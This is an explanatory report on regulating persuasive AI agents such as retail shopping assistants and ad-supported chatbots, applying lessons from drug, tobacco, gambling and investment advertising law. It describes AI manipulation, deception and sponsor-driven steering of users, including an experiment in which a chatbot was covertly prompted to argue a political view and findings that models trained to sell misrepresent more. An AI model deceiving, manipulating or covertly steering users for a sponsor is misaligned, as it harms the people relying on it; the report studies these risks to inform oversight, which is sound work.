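# Oversight of persuasive AI agents: lessons from drug promotion, tobacco, gambling and financial sales

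## Four regulated sales industries and the AI agents that now sell, advise and nudge

A persuasive AI agent is an AI system that converses with people, or acts for them, and influences what they buy, choose or do. Retailers and chatbot companies now offer such agents to the public, and some carry advertising. Legislators wrote most sales law with human salespeople and fixed advertisements in mind, and some of the strictest rules cover prescription drugs, tobacco, gambling and investments. Regulators of these four industries have spent decades working out what a seller may claim, who should check the claim and who should pay when a sale does harm. Their successes and failures are both relevant to overseeing AI agents that sell.

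### Why these four industries have their own rules

In most markets, customers keep sellers in check by taking their business elsewhere. Someone who buys bad bread soon notices and tries another baker, and general fraud law deals with the worst cases. These safeguards work badly when the seller knows far more than the buyer, profits from the sale regardless of what the buyer needs, and sells something whose harm appears long after the purchase.

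A patient who recovers after taking a medicine cannot tell whether the medicine worked or the illness passed on its own, and the prescribing doctor relies heavily on trials that the manufacturer ran. Economists call such products "credence goods" because buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them. A bad pension plan bought at 35 may look fine until the buyer is 65, long after the adviser received the commission. Cigarettes take decades to cause lung cancer. A casino operator knows the odds on every machine and often holds a record of what each regular customer has lost.

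The fit is weaker for tobacco and gambling, where addiction probably matters more than missing information. Almost every smoker now knows that cigarettes kill, and a gambler sees a loss within seconds, although the disease or the debt comes later. Disasters also had a lot to do with when laws were passed. The US Congress passed its 1938 drug law after an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, and its 1934 securities law after the stock market crash of 1929.

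The table gives the main regulators and the laws behind them, which legislatures have amended many times.

| Product | Typical sales contact | US regulators and laws | UK regulators and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | Company representatives visit doctors ("detailing"); in the US, also advertising to patients | Food and Drug Administration (FDA); Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act 1938 | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency; Human Medicines Regulations 2012 |
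| Tobacco | Shop counter, packet, and advertising where the law allows it | FDA; Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act 2009 | Department of Health and Social Care, local trading standards officers; Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002 and later acts |
| Gambling | Casino floor, betting shop, app; personal hosts for high spenders | State bodies such as the Nevada Gaming Control Board; state gaming laws; Indian Gaming Regulatory Act 1988 for tribal casinos | Gambling Commission; Gambling Act 2005 (Great Britain) |
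| Investments | Meeting or call with a broker or adviser; app | Securities and Exchange Commission, Financial Industry Regulatory Authority; Securities Exchange Act 1934, Investment Advisers Act 1940 | Financial Conduct Authority; Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 |

Three terms from these industries come up often. Suitability is the duty to recommend only what fits the customer's known needs and means. A fiduciary duty is the stricter legal duty to act loyally in another person's interest. A marker of harm is a behaviour, such as chasing losses, that suggests gambling is hurting the customer.

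An AI agent can create the same conditions in trades that never had them. It may draw on a full product catalogue and months of the user's earlier conversations, and a seller may be paying for it. The amount of harm depends on the product. A poor grocery recommendation costs a few dollars, but the same general-purpose assistant can be discussing a loan or a medicine an hour later. So it is unclear whether special rules should attach to the product, as they do in the four older industries, or to the agent.

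### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, has the most useful definitions of persuasion and its forms. It uses persuasion as the broad term for any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide. Deception, which the paper treats as a special case of manipulation, means instilling false beliefs.

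Suppose a customer with £20,000 in savings asks a bank's AI agent about an investment fund. If the agent writes that the fund charges 0.2% a year while her present one charges 1.5%, a difference of about £260 in the first year, it is using rational persuasion. If it writes that the fund cannot lose money, it is deceiving her. Suppose instead that she mentioned weeks ago that her father died and left the family nothing. The agent brings up his death, writes that her children need never go through the same, and asks her to sign tonight. This is manipulation even if every sentence is true, because the pressure comes from her grief and the deadline and has nothing to do with the fund.

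A message can deceive without containing a false statement. A series of true statements about a fund's five good years, for example, can lead a customer to believe that the fund never loses value. Advertising law therefore judges a message by its net impression, which is what a reasonable person takes from the whole of it. An inspector can compare that impression with the facts, but manipulation is much harder to police because it may not create any false belief.

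Scholars disagree about how to define persuasion and manipulation. Some count only rational appeals as persuasion, while others include force and threats. Many think manipulation has to be covert, but at least one philosopher has offered counterexamples. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session. The drafters of the EU's ban on certain manipulative AI still had to write this distinction into law.

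Steering means moving a user towards an option because it benefits someone other than the user. An agent can do this without lying to or tricking the user, for instance by giving sound reasons to buy one fund and leaving out a cheaper one. Researchers have started to measure steering in an experiment on sponsored books and in tests of models with sponsors.

### Three kinds of agent

Up to three companies can be involved in one conversation. The developer trains the model. The deployer offers it to customers and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user normally does not see. A sponsor pays to have its product favoured. The kinds of agent differ mostly in who pays and who makes the final decision.

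A merchant's seller works for a shop, and the customer can be expected to know it. Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, is the best-documented case. On Walmart's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (February 2026), the head of its US business, David Guggina, said that roughly half of the company's app users had tried Sparky. The chief executive, John Furner, said that customers who use it have an average order value about 35% higher than those who do not. Guggina went further, saying that Sparky "drives them to build bigger baskets".

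The 35% figure does not support that, because it compares different shoppers, and a gap this size can appear even if the assistant has no effect. Suppose a weekly shop comes to $100 and a top-up visit to $50, with or without Sparky. If 70% of Sparky users' orders are weekly shops, against 26% of everyone else's, the averages are $85 and $63, a gap of 35%. To measure an effect, Walmart would have to offer Sparky to a random half of its customers and compare the halves. Furner's newer figure, that Sparky users spend 40% more per order than others, has the same weakness. It appears in StatementDog's *沃爾瑪 (WMT) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, an investor website's transcript of the August 2026 call.

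Advertisers can also sponsor what a merchant's AI agent recommends. Walmart reported that its advertising businesses brought in $6.4 billion in its 2026 financial year, up 46%. In November 2025 Doug McMillon, then its chief executive, described a future app in which ads would appear "as recommendations or sponsored bundles", according to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Asked in February how advertising would work with AI agents, Furner said "we're all learning as we go".

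An adviser funded by sponsors is a harder case, because the user comes for advice and may not think of the conversation as a place where things are sold. ChatGPT is by far the largest example. OpenAI announced its plan for advertising in January 2026 and began the US test on 9 February, with logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the design. The system picks an ad by comparing advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. The ad appears in a labelled box visually separate from the answer. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. During the test, OpenAI kept ads away from users it believed to be under 18 and from "sensitive or regulated topics", such as health, mental health and politics, though it expected to expand as its safeguards matured.

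In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the answers, but a user cannot confirm this from the screen. The label shows that somebody paid for the box, but the user has to take the company's word that the unlabelled answer is free of advertising influence. Some technical designs would make the promise easier to check. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model first write an answer without advertising, and that an auction then place ready-made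 ads between the passages. In rival designs, advertisers bid while the model is writing, so their message becomes part of the answer. The paper cites earlier research in which ads blended in this way were hard to recognise.

Other agents nudge a user's behaviour or buy on the user's behalf. People often want to be nudged. El-Sayed and colleagues point to demand for persuasive techniques in weight management and educational coaching, where customers sign up to be pushed. Buying agents are newer. Walmart's Sparky can automatically reorder items that a customer has on repeat, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in May, so it both sells and buys. In the transcript of Walmart's *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026), a company speaker looked forward to putting weekly purchases "on autopilot". Such an agent may not need a sales pitch. If it chose the detergent whose maker pays the shop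 most, the customer would receive the delivery without seeing any message that could be called misleading.

### How well AI persuades

The strongest evidence on persuasive skill comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. AI moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by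 about 7 pence and one with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the lead. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were nearly unable to tell who had given them false information. This matters for rules on substantiation, the evidence a seller must hold before making a factual claim, because a drug advertisement may contain a handful of claims, while a single chat with the AI contained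 dozens in a median of 14 minutes.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people the researchers reached again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring in politics, where the vote may be months away, but a customer can buy within a minute of the pitch. The experiments did not involve purchases or include experienced salespeople, who might do better than debaters.

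Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for their own purposes. For one group, they changed the system prompt so that for eight weeks the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. That group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

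Part of the reason is that the assistant rarely mentioned basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw a mention. But people who did see one moved only slightly more, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing mention also seems to be a weak form of persuasion. Users also rated the altered assistant as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

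Neither team studied purchases, so it is uncertain how far this carries over to selling. The shortage of openings, at least, seems specific to politics. Someone who asks an assistant which mattress to buy has already raised the subject, and OpenAI tells advertisers that its users are often comparing ideas or working toward a decision. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they prompted to present social media favourably to a random half. The prompt moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the main result, and over half of the shift remained three weeks later. A sales agent that answers a direct question is probably closer to this case than to the stealth one.

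### Four questions for every mechanism

An old rule may fail on AI agents for reasons unrelated to how well it worked on people. Asking four questions reveals most of those reasons.

An overseer can check a cigarette packet by looking at it, but may need a recording of the call to check a broker. An AI agent's conversations will show false claims, but the cause of steering may lie in the system prompt, a sponsor's contract or the training reward, which is the score that training pushes a model to raise. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could still catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes, and they suggest audits that compare answers to the same prompts over time. Catching it could take a lot of reading. Based on their figures, an auditor who drew 100 of the treated group's conversations at random would expect three or four to mention basic income,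 and would need to compare them with the unaltered assistant's conversations before calling that a bias.

Regulators have long used mystery shopping, in which testers pose as customers, but each visit takes up a person's time. The equivalent for an AI agent is a test conversation, a scripted exchange that measures how the agent behaves. A computer can run thousands of these, so it should take much less staff time to estimate a violation rate, the share of checked sales or conversations that break a rule. Human review of real conversations is harder to scale. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had just one conversation a week, a person reviewing one in a million would have to read 1,200 transcripts every week.

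An overseer can hold a broker to account by taking away the broker's licence, and fear of losing it affects how the broker behaves on the next call. An AI agent has no licence or income to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a company. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, which makes it fairly simple to identify the company responsible. Walmart, however, said in February that it was developing AI through partnerships with technology companies. When an agent built that way makes a false claim about a sponsor's product, the developer, the deployer and the sponsor can each blame the other two.

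Advance review is harder to apply when an AI agent writes a new message for each user. A regulator who approves a television advertisement has approved what every viewer will see. In the design by Xu and colleagues, the company running the chatbot can also screen the ready-made ads in advance, because their text typically stays the same for weeks. But an answer written for one person does not exist until that person asks. El-Sayed and colleagues add that an AI system can adjust its approach in real time to what the user has just written, and can work in steps small enough to go unnoticed over a long exchange. Reviewing a thousand such conversations gives a reviewer some idea of how often the agent goes wrong, but the reviewer still cannot check the next conversation before it happens.

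## Claim substantiation: evidence held before a claim is made

A regulator who cannot read every sales message in advance can still require sellers to have evidence for their claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in most trades, requires sellers to have a reasonable basis for every factual claim before they make it. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the seller lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, without proving the claim false.

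The FTC set this standard in 1972, in a case about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn treatment. The law review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* quotes the agency's warning that an unsupported claim would be unlawful even if it was true. The FTC's reason was that a buyer "should not be compelled to enter into an economic gamble" over whether a product works (quoted in BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*). One test by Pfizer could replace separate trials by every customer, each of whom would have to buy the product and use it on a sunburn.

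### How the FTC tests a claim

The FTC first works out what an advertisement claims, whether expressly or by implication. It looks at the net impression and treats the advertisement as making a claim if at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would probably take that claim from it. One magazine advertisement for pomegranate juice showed an intravenous tube running through the bottle under the headline "Life support". The text praised antioxidants and recommended eight ounces a day. An FTC judge found that the advertisement implied that the juice prevents or reduces the risk of heart disease.

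The evidence a seller needs depends partly on whether the advertisement mentions proof. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have the tests, and one who writes "medically proven" must have enough evidence to satisfy scientists in the field. Lawyers call these establishment claims because they present the matter as scientifically settled. If the advertisement does not mention proof, the seller needs only a reasonable basis, and how much evidence that requires depends on factors from the Pfizer decision. The FTC's (1984) policy statement on substantiation lists six: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of producing evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable.

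The factors can support requiring different amounts of evidence. The claim "This jacket is waterproof" needs a modest test, since testing is cheap and the worst a false claim would do is let the customer get wet. "This tea lowers blood pressure" needs far more evidence, even though trials are expensive, because someone who believes it may stop taking medicine.

Finally, the seller must have held the evidence before making the claim. A study run afterwards does not meet this requirement, though the FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, how good the earlier evidence was, and how broad an order should be. To find a seller liable, the FTC must also show that the claim would matter to someone deciding whether to buy.

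### POM Wonderful and the 30% figure

POM Wonderful is a Californian company that sells pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010 its owners and their companies had spent more than $35 million on over 100 studies. POM's advertisements cited this research to suggest that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Judge Srinivasan (2015), in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, reviewed the main studies for the federal appeals court in Washington.

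The best-known figure, a drop of up to 30% in artery wall thickness among juice drinkers, came from a study in which ten patients with narrowed neck arteries drank the juice for a year and nine others did not. Two larger trials, finished in 2005 and 2006, randomly assigned 73 and 289 people to juice or a placebo and found no significant difference between the groups. POM spent $1 million in 2008 and 2009 on a campaign that repeated the 30% figure and mentioned neither trial.

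POM's claims about the other two diseases followed a similar pattern. It advertised a study of 46 men with prostate cancer in which the rise of a marker of tumour growth slowed sharply. The study had no control group, and all the men had already had treatment, such as surgery or radiation, that commonly slows this rise anyway. In the erectile dysfunction trial, the juice did better than the placebo on a single unvalidated question, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). The difference on the validated 15-question scale was far from significant (p = 0.72). POM's press release named both measures but gave results only for the single question.

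The FTC found false or misleading claims in 36 advertisements and other promotional items. Experts had testified that only randomised controlled trials can establish that a food treats or prevents a disease, and the FTC concluded that none of the studies POM cited was adequate. POM replied that some of its later advertisements had called the results "preliminary" or "promising". The FTC answered that one or two adjectives do not change the net impression of an otherwise positive advertisement, and that "promising" is itself praise. It added that the result might have been different if the advertisements had plainly stated that the evidence was inconclusive.

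POM also argued that randomised trials cost too much to demand for a fruit juice. Srinivasan answered that POM needed them because of the claims it had chosen to make, and that it could have made a weaker claim and disclosed the limits of the research. But the court did narrow the FTC's order, which had required POM to have two randomised trials before making any disease claim in future. It reduced the requirement to one trial on free speech grounds, reasoning that a blanket demand for two could keep true and useful health information from the public.

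### The stricter standard for drugs

Drug companies have less room to argue about what the evidence shows. Before a drug goes on sale, the FDA reviews the trials and approves a label that states what the drug is for, how well it worked and what harm it can do. Promotion must agree with the label and balance benefits with risks. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) traces the duty to summarise side effects, effectiveness and contraindications (reasons a patient should not take the drug) to regulations of 1963. Companies must submit promotional material to the FDA when they first use it.

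The FDA usually objects to misleading promotion by letter. The milder kind, an "untitled letter", asks the company to respond within 15 working days. These letters are allegations, not court rulings, but they give more detailed reasoning than most advertising cases do.

In April 2026 the FDA wrote to Incyte about the website for Niktimvo, a treatment for chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. The site stated that 75% of people (59 out of 79) had a response. The number was correct, but according to the drug's label, all 59 responses were partial. *FDA warns three firms for GMP violations, cites Incyte for misleading claims* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the passage in which the FDA cited the label. The page defined "complete" and "partial" response, but the definitions did not tell patients that every response was partial. The FDA decided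 that they did not correct the overall impression, according to a summary of the letter by the law firm Covington (2026).

The site also promised "fast and lasting responses". The median time to a first response was 1.5 months, and the median response lasted 1.9 months before the patient got worse, died or started another treatment. Incyte's more favourable figure was that 60% of patients who responded continued to respond for at least a year. Fierce Pharma's *FDA lambasts Incyte over ‘misleading’ Niktimvo claims* (2026) reported the FDA's objection that this figure left out patients whose disease had progressed. Within a month, the FDA (2026) wrote again that Incyte appeared to have dealt with the violations.

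A day after its first letter to Incyte, the FDA (2026) wrote to Alnylam about Amvuttra, a drug for ATTR-CM, a heart disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. Alnylam had headed its page "Proven to help people with ATTR-CM live longer" and stated that the risk of death over three and a half years was 36% lower with the drug than with a placebo, and that 80% of patients on the drug survived that long, compared with 72% on the placebo.

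The trial compared the drug with a placebo for up to three years, without patients or doctors knowing who was getting which. In the open-label extension that followed, everyone still in the study knowingly took Amvuttra. The figures on the page included six months of this extension, when there was no longer a placebo group. The FDA wrote that deaths in those months might reflect the drug, the course of the disease or differences between the patients who stayed and those who left. Alnylam could reply that giving an effective drug to the placebo group should narrow the gap in survival, so its figures might even understate the benefit. That is a fair point about the likely direction of one bias, but the other biases remain, and the figures still fall well short of "proven".

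Alnylam's page carried a disclaimer that the analysis was not in the original study plan and that "other factors could have influenced the results". The FTC had suggested that similar wording might help POM. The FDA rejected the disclaimer because the extension could not support the claim at all, and a disclaimer does not supply missing evidence. Readers would also have had to reconcile it with a headline containing the word "proven". According to Fierce Pharma's *Alnylam rebuked by FDA over efficacy claims on Amvuttra website*, the claims were still on the site on 7 May, two weeks after the letter.

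A television advertisement for Johnson & Johnson's Tremfya shows how a true percentage can mislead when it counts only some patients. The advertisement said that about one in two patients were in remission after a year. According to Covington (2026), the FDA objected that the study behind this figure included only people who had responded to treatment in the first 12 weeks, and that 38–39% of those who started treatment had not. If none of the people excluded later went into remission, the rate among everyone who started treatment was about 31%.

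Lawyers who advise the industry think the FDA has sometimes overreached. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026), for example, argues that the FDA departed from its own precedent in a letter about a video for an injectable incretin drug, the class that includes Ozempic.

### Promises about investments

Investment regulators also demand evidence, but they ban some claims outright. Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, prohibits claims that are false, misleading, exaggerated, unwarranted or promissory. "This fund will double your money in five years" is promissory, and no broker could have evidence for it because nobody has data on the next five years. For ordinary factual claims, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a marketing rule that is closer to the FTC's approach. It requires an investment adviser to reasonably believe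 that it could substantiate any material statement of fact if the SEC asked.

### Claims that nobody has reviewed

The FTC's 1984 statement covers claims "however conveyed", so it should apply to a chat as much as to a billboard. Complying is harder in a chat, because lawyers cannot check a reply against supporting studies before the agent writes it. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Training a model to sell can also make it misrepresent more.

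Jason Cober, who worked at the FDA for 17 years, told a conference in March 2026 that no agency guideline explains how to use AI in drug promotion, according to RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory staff.

Net impression also needs some adjustment. The FTC asks what a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take from an advertisement that thousands of people have seen, but only one person sees a given chat. So an investigator would have to ask what reasonable people in that customer's position would have understood, given everything the agent had already told her.

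Three designs could make the standard workable. They are proposals, and they can be combined.

The strictest approach is a register of approved claims. Staff write down each claim the agent may make, its supporting evidence, the customers it applies to and any qualification that must go with it. The agent finds the entry that answers the customer's question and sends it word for word. If there is no entry, it says it cannot answer. This approach comes closest to existing practice in the drug industry, where company committees review promotional material before use. The drawback is that customers will ask questions staff did not anticipate, and an agent that keeps declining to answer is not much better than a list of frequently asked questions.

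Small changes of wording can make an approved claim misleading, so letting the agent rephrase approved claims is a risky compromise. The FDA approved Beyfortus, an antibody for infants, to prevent *lower respiratory tract* disease from a common virus called RSV. Emails to doctors promoted it for preventing "RSV disease", which also includes infections of the nose and throat. The full wording appeared further down, but the FDA still found the emails misleading, according to *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter*, an article by the law firm AGG. A language model rephrasing the claim to sound natural could easily drop "lower respiratory tract" too.

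A register also needs upkeep. The evidence for POM's 30% figure was weak in 2004 and much weaker after the two larger trials. Staff would need to give each entry a review date and withdraw it if the evidence for it weakens.

Automatic claim extraction gives the agent more freedom. The agent drafts a reply, and a second model splits the draft into separate claims, looks up the evidence for each and judges whether it is strong enough. Unsupported claims go back for rewriting. The check has to run before the customer sees the reply, because evidence found afterwards would not meet the FTC's standard. The check would also leave a log, so an investigator could see what evidence the deployer had for any claim when the agent made it. A filter could block promises of investment returns without looking up evidence, although it will catch "guaranteed 8% a year" more reliably than "you'll be able to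 retire at 60".

The checker would have to be very accurate. If 5% of an agent's claims lack support and the checker catches nine in ten of these, one claim in 200 is unsupported and still gets through. In a conversation with 37 claims, the chance that at least one unsupported claim reaches the customer is about 17%, if the errors are independent.

Lawmakers could also let the deployer choose its own method and hold it responsible for whatever its agent says. A Canadian tribunal did roughly this in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. US law already leans this way. Srinivasan noted that when the FTC seeks only an order to stop, a company cannot defend itself by saying that it spread a false advertisement unknowingly. For the same reason, a company should not be able to defend itself by saying that its model made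 up the claim. But relying on this alone requires someone to notice the false claim, and a customer who believed it may never do so.

A register is probably worth the lost flexibility for claims about interest rates, investment returns and the effects of medicines, because these claims do the most harm when wrong and are few enough to write down. Extraction suits the rest of the conversation, and liability gives the deployer a reason to use both methods properly.

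### A loan pitch in three sentences

Suppose a customer owes $10,000 on credit cards at 22% interest and pays $400 a month. A lender's AI agent offers her a seven-year loan at 15% and writes: "This loan has a lower interest rate than your cards and would cut your monthly payment from $400 to $193. Most customers like you see their credit score rise within six months. It's the right choice for you, and you can finally stop worrying about money." This message contains at least seven claims.

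| Claim | Express or implied | Evidence the lender needs before the agent sends it |
|---|---|---|
| The loan's rate is lower than her cards' rate | Express | Her card statements and the rate she would actually get, rather than the lowest rate advertised |
| Her payment would fall from $400 to $193 | Express | Her current payments; the loan's amount, rate, length and fees; a correct calculation |
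| Most customers like her see their score rise within six months | Express | Scores before and after for all similar borrowers, including those who missed payments, and a definition of "like you" |
| The loan causes the rise | Implied | A comparison with similar people who did not take the loan |
| The loan is right for her | Express | Her income, spending, other debts and plans, and a comparison with the alternatives, including keeping the cards |
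| Her money worries will end | Express | Research on borrowers' finances and stress after taking the loan; without it, the agent should drop the claim |
| She will be better off overall | Implied by the whole pitch | The total cost of the loan and of keeping the cards |

The claims about similar customers need the same care as the Tremfya figures. If the lender counted only borrowers who were still paying on time after six months, it would have left out the borrowers whose scores were most likely to fall.

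A claim that a product suits a particular customer raises a new problem for substantiation, because much of the evidence is about the customer. No trial can show in advance that a loan suits a particular borrower. The lender can, however, have an approved method that lists the facts the agent must collect and the calculation to run on them. This also makes some violations easy to find. If the transcript shows that the agent never asked about the borrower's income, the agent had no basis for writing that the loan was right for her, however good the loan was.

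The first sentence of the pitch is true, and a checker that looked only at express claims would pass it. But the lower rate and lower payment together suggest that the loan would save the customer money, when it would cost her about $2,700 more in interest. If she stops using her cards and keeps paying $400 a month, she will clear them in 34 months and pay about $3,500 in interest. With the loan, she would pay about $6,200 in interest because she would be paying for seven years.

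### What a claim-by-claim check misses

The law does cover cases like this. The FTC Act requires the FTC to consider whether an advertisement leaves out facts that matter in light of what it does say. AGG's *Gimme Shelter* (2026), a review of that spring's FDA letters, finds that the FDA takes the same approach, so accurate statements can still amount to a violation if together they exaggerate the benefit or play down the risk. The automated method checks a message piece by piece, so it can miss a misleading impression that comes from the whole. For example, POM advertised that its pills were "backed by $34 million in medical research". A checker could match that figure to the company's accounts and approve the claim, but the FTC thought that boasting about the money made the science seem more settled than it was.

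Emphasis is a related problem. According to Covington, the FDA objected to the website for Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal, because it displayed the benefits in plain view but made visitors click on a heading to see the side effects. A chat has no comparable layout to inspect. An agent might mention a loan's total cost once, in its second message, and then repeat the low monthly payment in each of the next ten. Every message would pass an accuracy check, but the customer would probably remember the monthly payment better than the total cost.

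Some pressure involves no factual claim. The FTC's standard covers objective assertions, so it does little to restrain an agent that brings up a customer's dead father and asks her to sign tonight.

A deployer could catch more of these problems by testing what people believe after reading its agent's conversations. The FTC treats consumer surveys as useful evidence of what an advertisement leads people to expect. A lender could show real transcripts, with names removed, to a few hundred people and ask whether the loan would cost more or less in total than keeping the cards. If most of them answered incorrectly, the agent would be misleading customers, even if every sentence it wrote had a source.

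Such a test would still miss an agent that accurately describes a sponsor's loan, including its total cost, but never mentions a cheaper loan from another lender. The customer would answer every question about the sponsor's loan correctly. Ordinary advertising law gives her little help, because a seller generally has no duty to mention a rival's lower price.

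## Approval, filing and product testing before use

Besides requiring evidence for claims, regulators in all four industries want someone to review certain messages or products before they reach customers, or at least to have a copy when they do.

| Control | Who submits what | Who decides | How long it takes | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker advertising (US) | Staff submit the text to a qualified supervisor at their own firm | The supervisor | As long as the firm needs | Errors the supervisor misses; messages to small audiences |
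| Drug promotion (US) | The company sends the FDA a copy at first use | The company | No wait | Whatever the FDA does not read or the company does not file |
| Drug promotion (UK) | Staff submit the final version to a named signatory | The signatory, a doctor or pharmacist acting for the company | As long as the company needs | Errors by a signatory whom the company pays |
| Reduced-risk tobacco claims (US) | The manufacturer sends the FDA its research and the proposed claim | The FDA | Often years | Wrong predictions about who will use the product |
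| Online gambling games (Great Britain) | The operator sends the software to a laboratory and the laboratory's report to the regulator | The laboratory | Until the laboratory finishes | Rare faults; harmful designs that the laboratory does not test |

### Advertisements for investments and drugs

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) sorts a broker's written messages by audience size. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a retail communication as a message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam) must generally approve it before the firm uses it. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm may review after sending. Firms must also file some kinds of retail communication with FINRA, usually within ten business days of first use.

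A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it, so FINRA's reviews of filed material also check the principals' work. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports that from 2023 to 2025, staff found violations in 10% of the 172,898 communications filed after first use and 24% of the 4,501 filed before use. Most of the violations in the second group came from firms in their first year, which must file widely distributed material in advance. Of their 1,295 filings, 889 (69%) broke the rules. Without those filings, the rate for advance filings is about 6%. The figures exclude bad drafts that principals stopped, so they don't measure how much approval achieves overall, but they do suggest that approval inside an inexperienced firm does little to prevent violations.

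FINRA's review of material already in use averaged 15 business days in 2025, down from 38 in 2023. A firm that files on the last permitted day could therefore run a misleading advertisement for about five weeks before FINRA objects.

The FDA has less control over promotion before it is used. US law bars it from requiring prior approval of a drug advertisement except in extraordinary circumstances. Companies must instead send the FDA a copy with Form FDA 2253 when they first distribute or publish the material (FDA, 1998), but they need not wait for a reply. The rules are stricter for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence. While the FDA is still reviewing such a drug, companies must submit the promotional material they plan to use in the first 120 days after approval. FDA instructions require them to submit later material at least 30 days before use.

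Any company can also ask the FDA for comments on its launch campaign. The agency aims to reply within 45 days, and an older copy of its *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics* lists 13 such reviews in the six months to March 2024.

Filing promotional material is only useful if somebody reads it. The FDA's promotion office routinely sent more than 100 letters a year in the late 1990s but only seven in 2018, according to RAPS's *OPDP Enforcement Letters in 2018*. Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025), a law firm's review, counts five in 2023, five in 2024 and then nearly 100 in one week of September 2025. eMarketer's *FDA Drug Ad Enforcement Surged in 2025* (2026) has a lower count, 74 for the whole year, apparently because it leaves out pharmacy-made copies of drugs. Even on that count, letters rose about fifteenfold in a year. Drug advertising cannot have worsened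 that much, so the number of letters mostly reflects how hard the FDA was looking. The FDA has since slowed down, reaching its 21st letter of 2026 in July, according to the FDA Law Blog (2026).

Companies may also fail to file material they do not consider advertising. One of the 2025 letters concerned an interview in which the comedian Kenan Thompson discussed a prescription product without mentioning its risks. Hall Render reports that the FDA treated the interview as promotion. The same filing problem would arise constantly with an AI agent, which can move from general health information to a sponsor's product and back within one conversation.

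Under the code of practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, a company may not issue promotional material until a doctor or pharmacist has examined the final version and signed a certificate that it follows the code and presents the facts fairly. The company gives its signatories' names to the medicines regulator and to the body that runs the code, and it must have material certified again at least every two years if it stays in use. The signatory works for the company, which is an obvious weakness, but the certificate records that a specific person approved the material.

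### Tobacco claims and the whole population

A US tobacco company may not advertise a product as less harmful than cigarettes until the FDA authorises the claim. Under the 2009 tobacco law, the company must show that the product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the whole population, including people who do not use tobacco. A lower standard applies to claims that a product reduces exposure to harmful chemicals.

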